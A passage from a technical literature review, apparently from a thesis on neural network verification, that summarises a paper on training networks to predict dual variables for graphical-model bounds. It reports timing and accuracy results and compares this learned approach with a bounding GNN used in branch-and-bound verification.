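The recent work most similar to the bounding GNN is from outside verification. In *Neural Dual Bounds*, Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to output dual variables for probabilistic graphical models, which describe the dependencies among many variables. A common task with these models is to find the most probable combination of values.

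Exact search is often too slow, so solvers divide the variables into overlapping clusters and maximise each cluster's score separately. The sum of the maxima is an upper bound on the best total score, because the separate maximisations may assign different values to a shared variable. In one of the paper's examples, three clusters have maxima of 7, 8 and 4, so the bound is 19, but the best consistent combination scores 17.

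To tighten the bound, for each value of a shared variable, a solver adds a number to one cluster's score and subtracts the same number from its neighbour's. This leaves the total score of every consistent combination unchanged, so any numbers give a valid bound. In the example, a good choice changes the maxima to 9, 7 and 1, and the bound becomes exactly 17. Lagrangian decomposition uses the same idea, with two copies of a hidden value in place of two clusters' copies of a variable.

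Vyas and colleagues train a network to output all these numbers at once, using the bound itself as the training objective. An existing iterative method then improves them. The prediction takes under 0.4 milliseconds and one iteration takes 1.6 to 131 milliseconds, so the prediction saves time overall if it removes even one iteration. It helps mainly in the early iterations. On one image-segmentation model, the average distance from the best possible bound after ten iterations was 0.38 with the prediction and 1.88 without it. On the grid models, the prediction made little difference, and after enough iterations the bounds with and without it are nearly the same.

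They also compared learning with simple reuse on a series of related problems in which penalties for extra constraints change at every step. The table shows the average distance from the best bound after ten iterations, for one model of each type.

| Starting point | Bayesian network (BN_12) | Segmentation model (Seg_14) | Grid model (Grids_28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers 0 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 82.7 |
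| Trained network | 0.52 | 0.83 | 84.2 |
| Solution of the previous problem | 0.08 | 9.49 | 1,019 |
| Trained network, updated at every step | 0.10 | 0.08 | 53.0 |

On the Bayesian networks, where successive solutions were close together, reusing the previous solution worked about as well as learning. On the segmentation and grid models, starting from the previous solution was worse than starting from zero. Most of the benefit of learning came from continued training on the latest problems. The comparison counts iterations, so it leaves out the time this training takes.

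Branch-and-bound verification is probably more like the Bayesian networks, because a split adds only one constraint. This supports the idea that a trained network helps little when a verifier can start from the parent's solution, though the evidence comes from a different kind of problem.

The two methods differ most in transfer. Vyas and colleagues use an ordinary network with one output for each number it predicts, so it fits only one division of one model into clusters. A new graph or a different cluster size requires new training. They propose a GNN to remove this limit, but they leave open whether its predictions would transfer well between graphs.

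The bounding GNN of 2021 was trained only on the Base network and also saved time on Wide and Deep, but this is only partial evidence that learned bounding transfers between networks, because Wide and Deep closely resemble Base.
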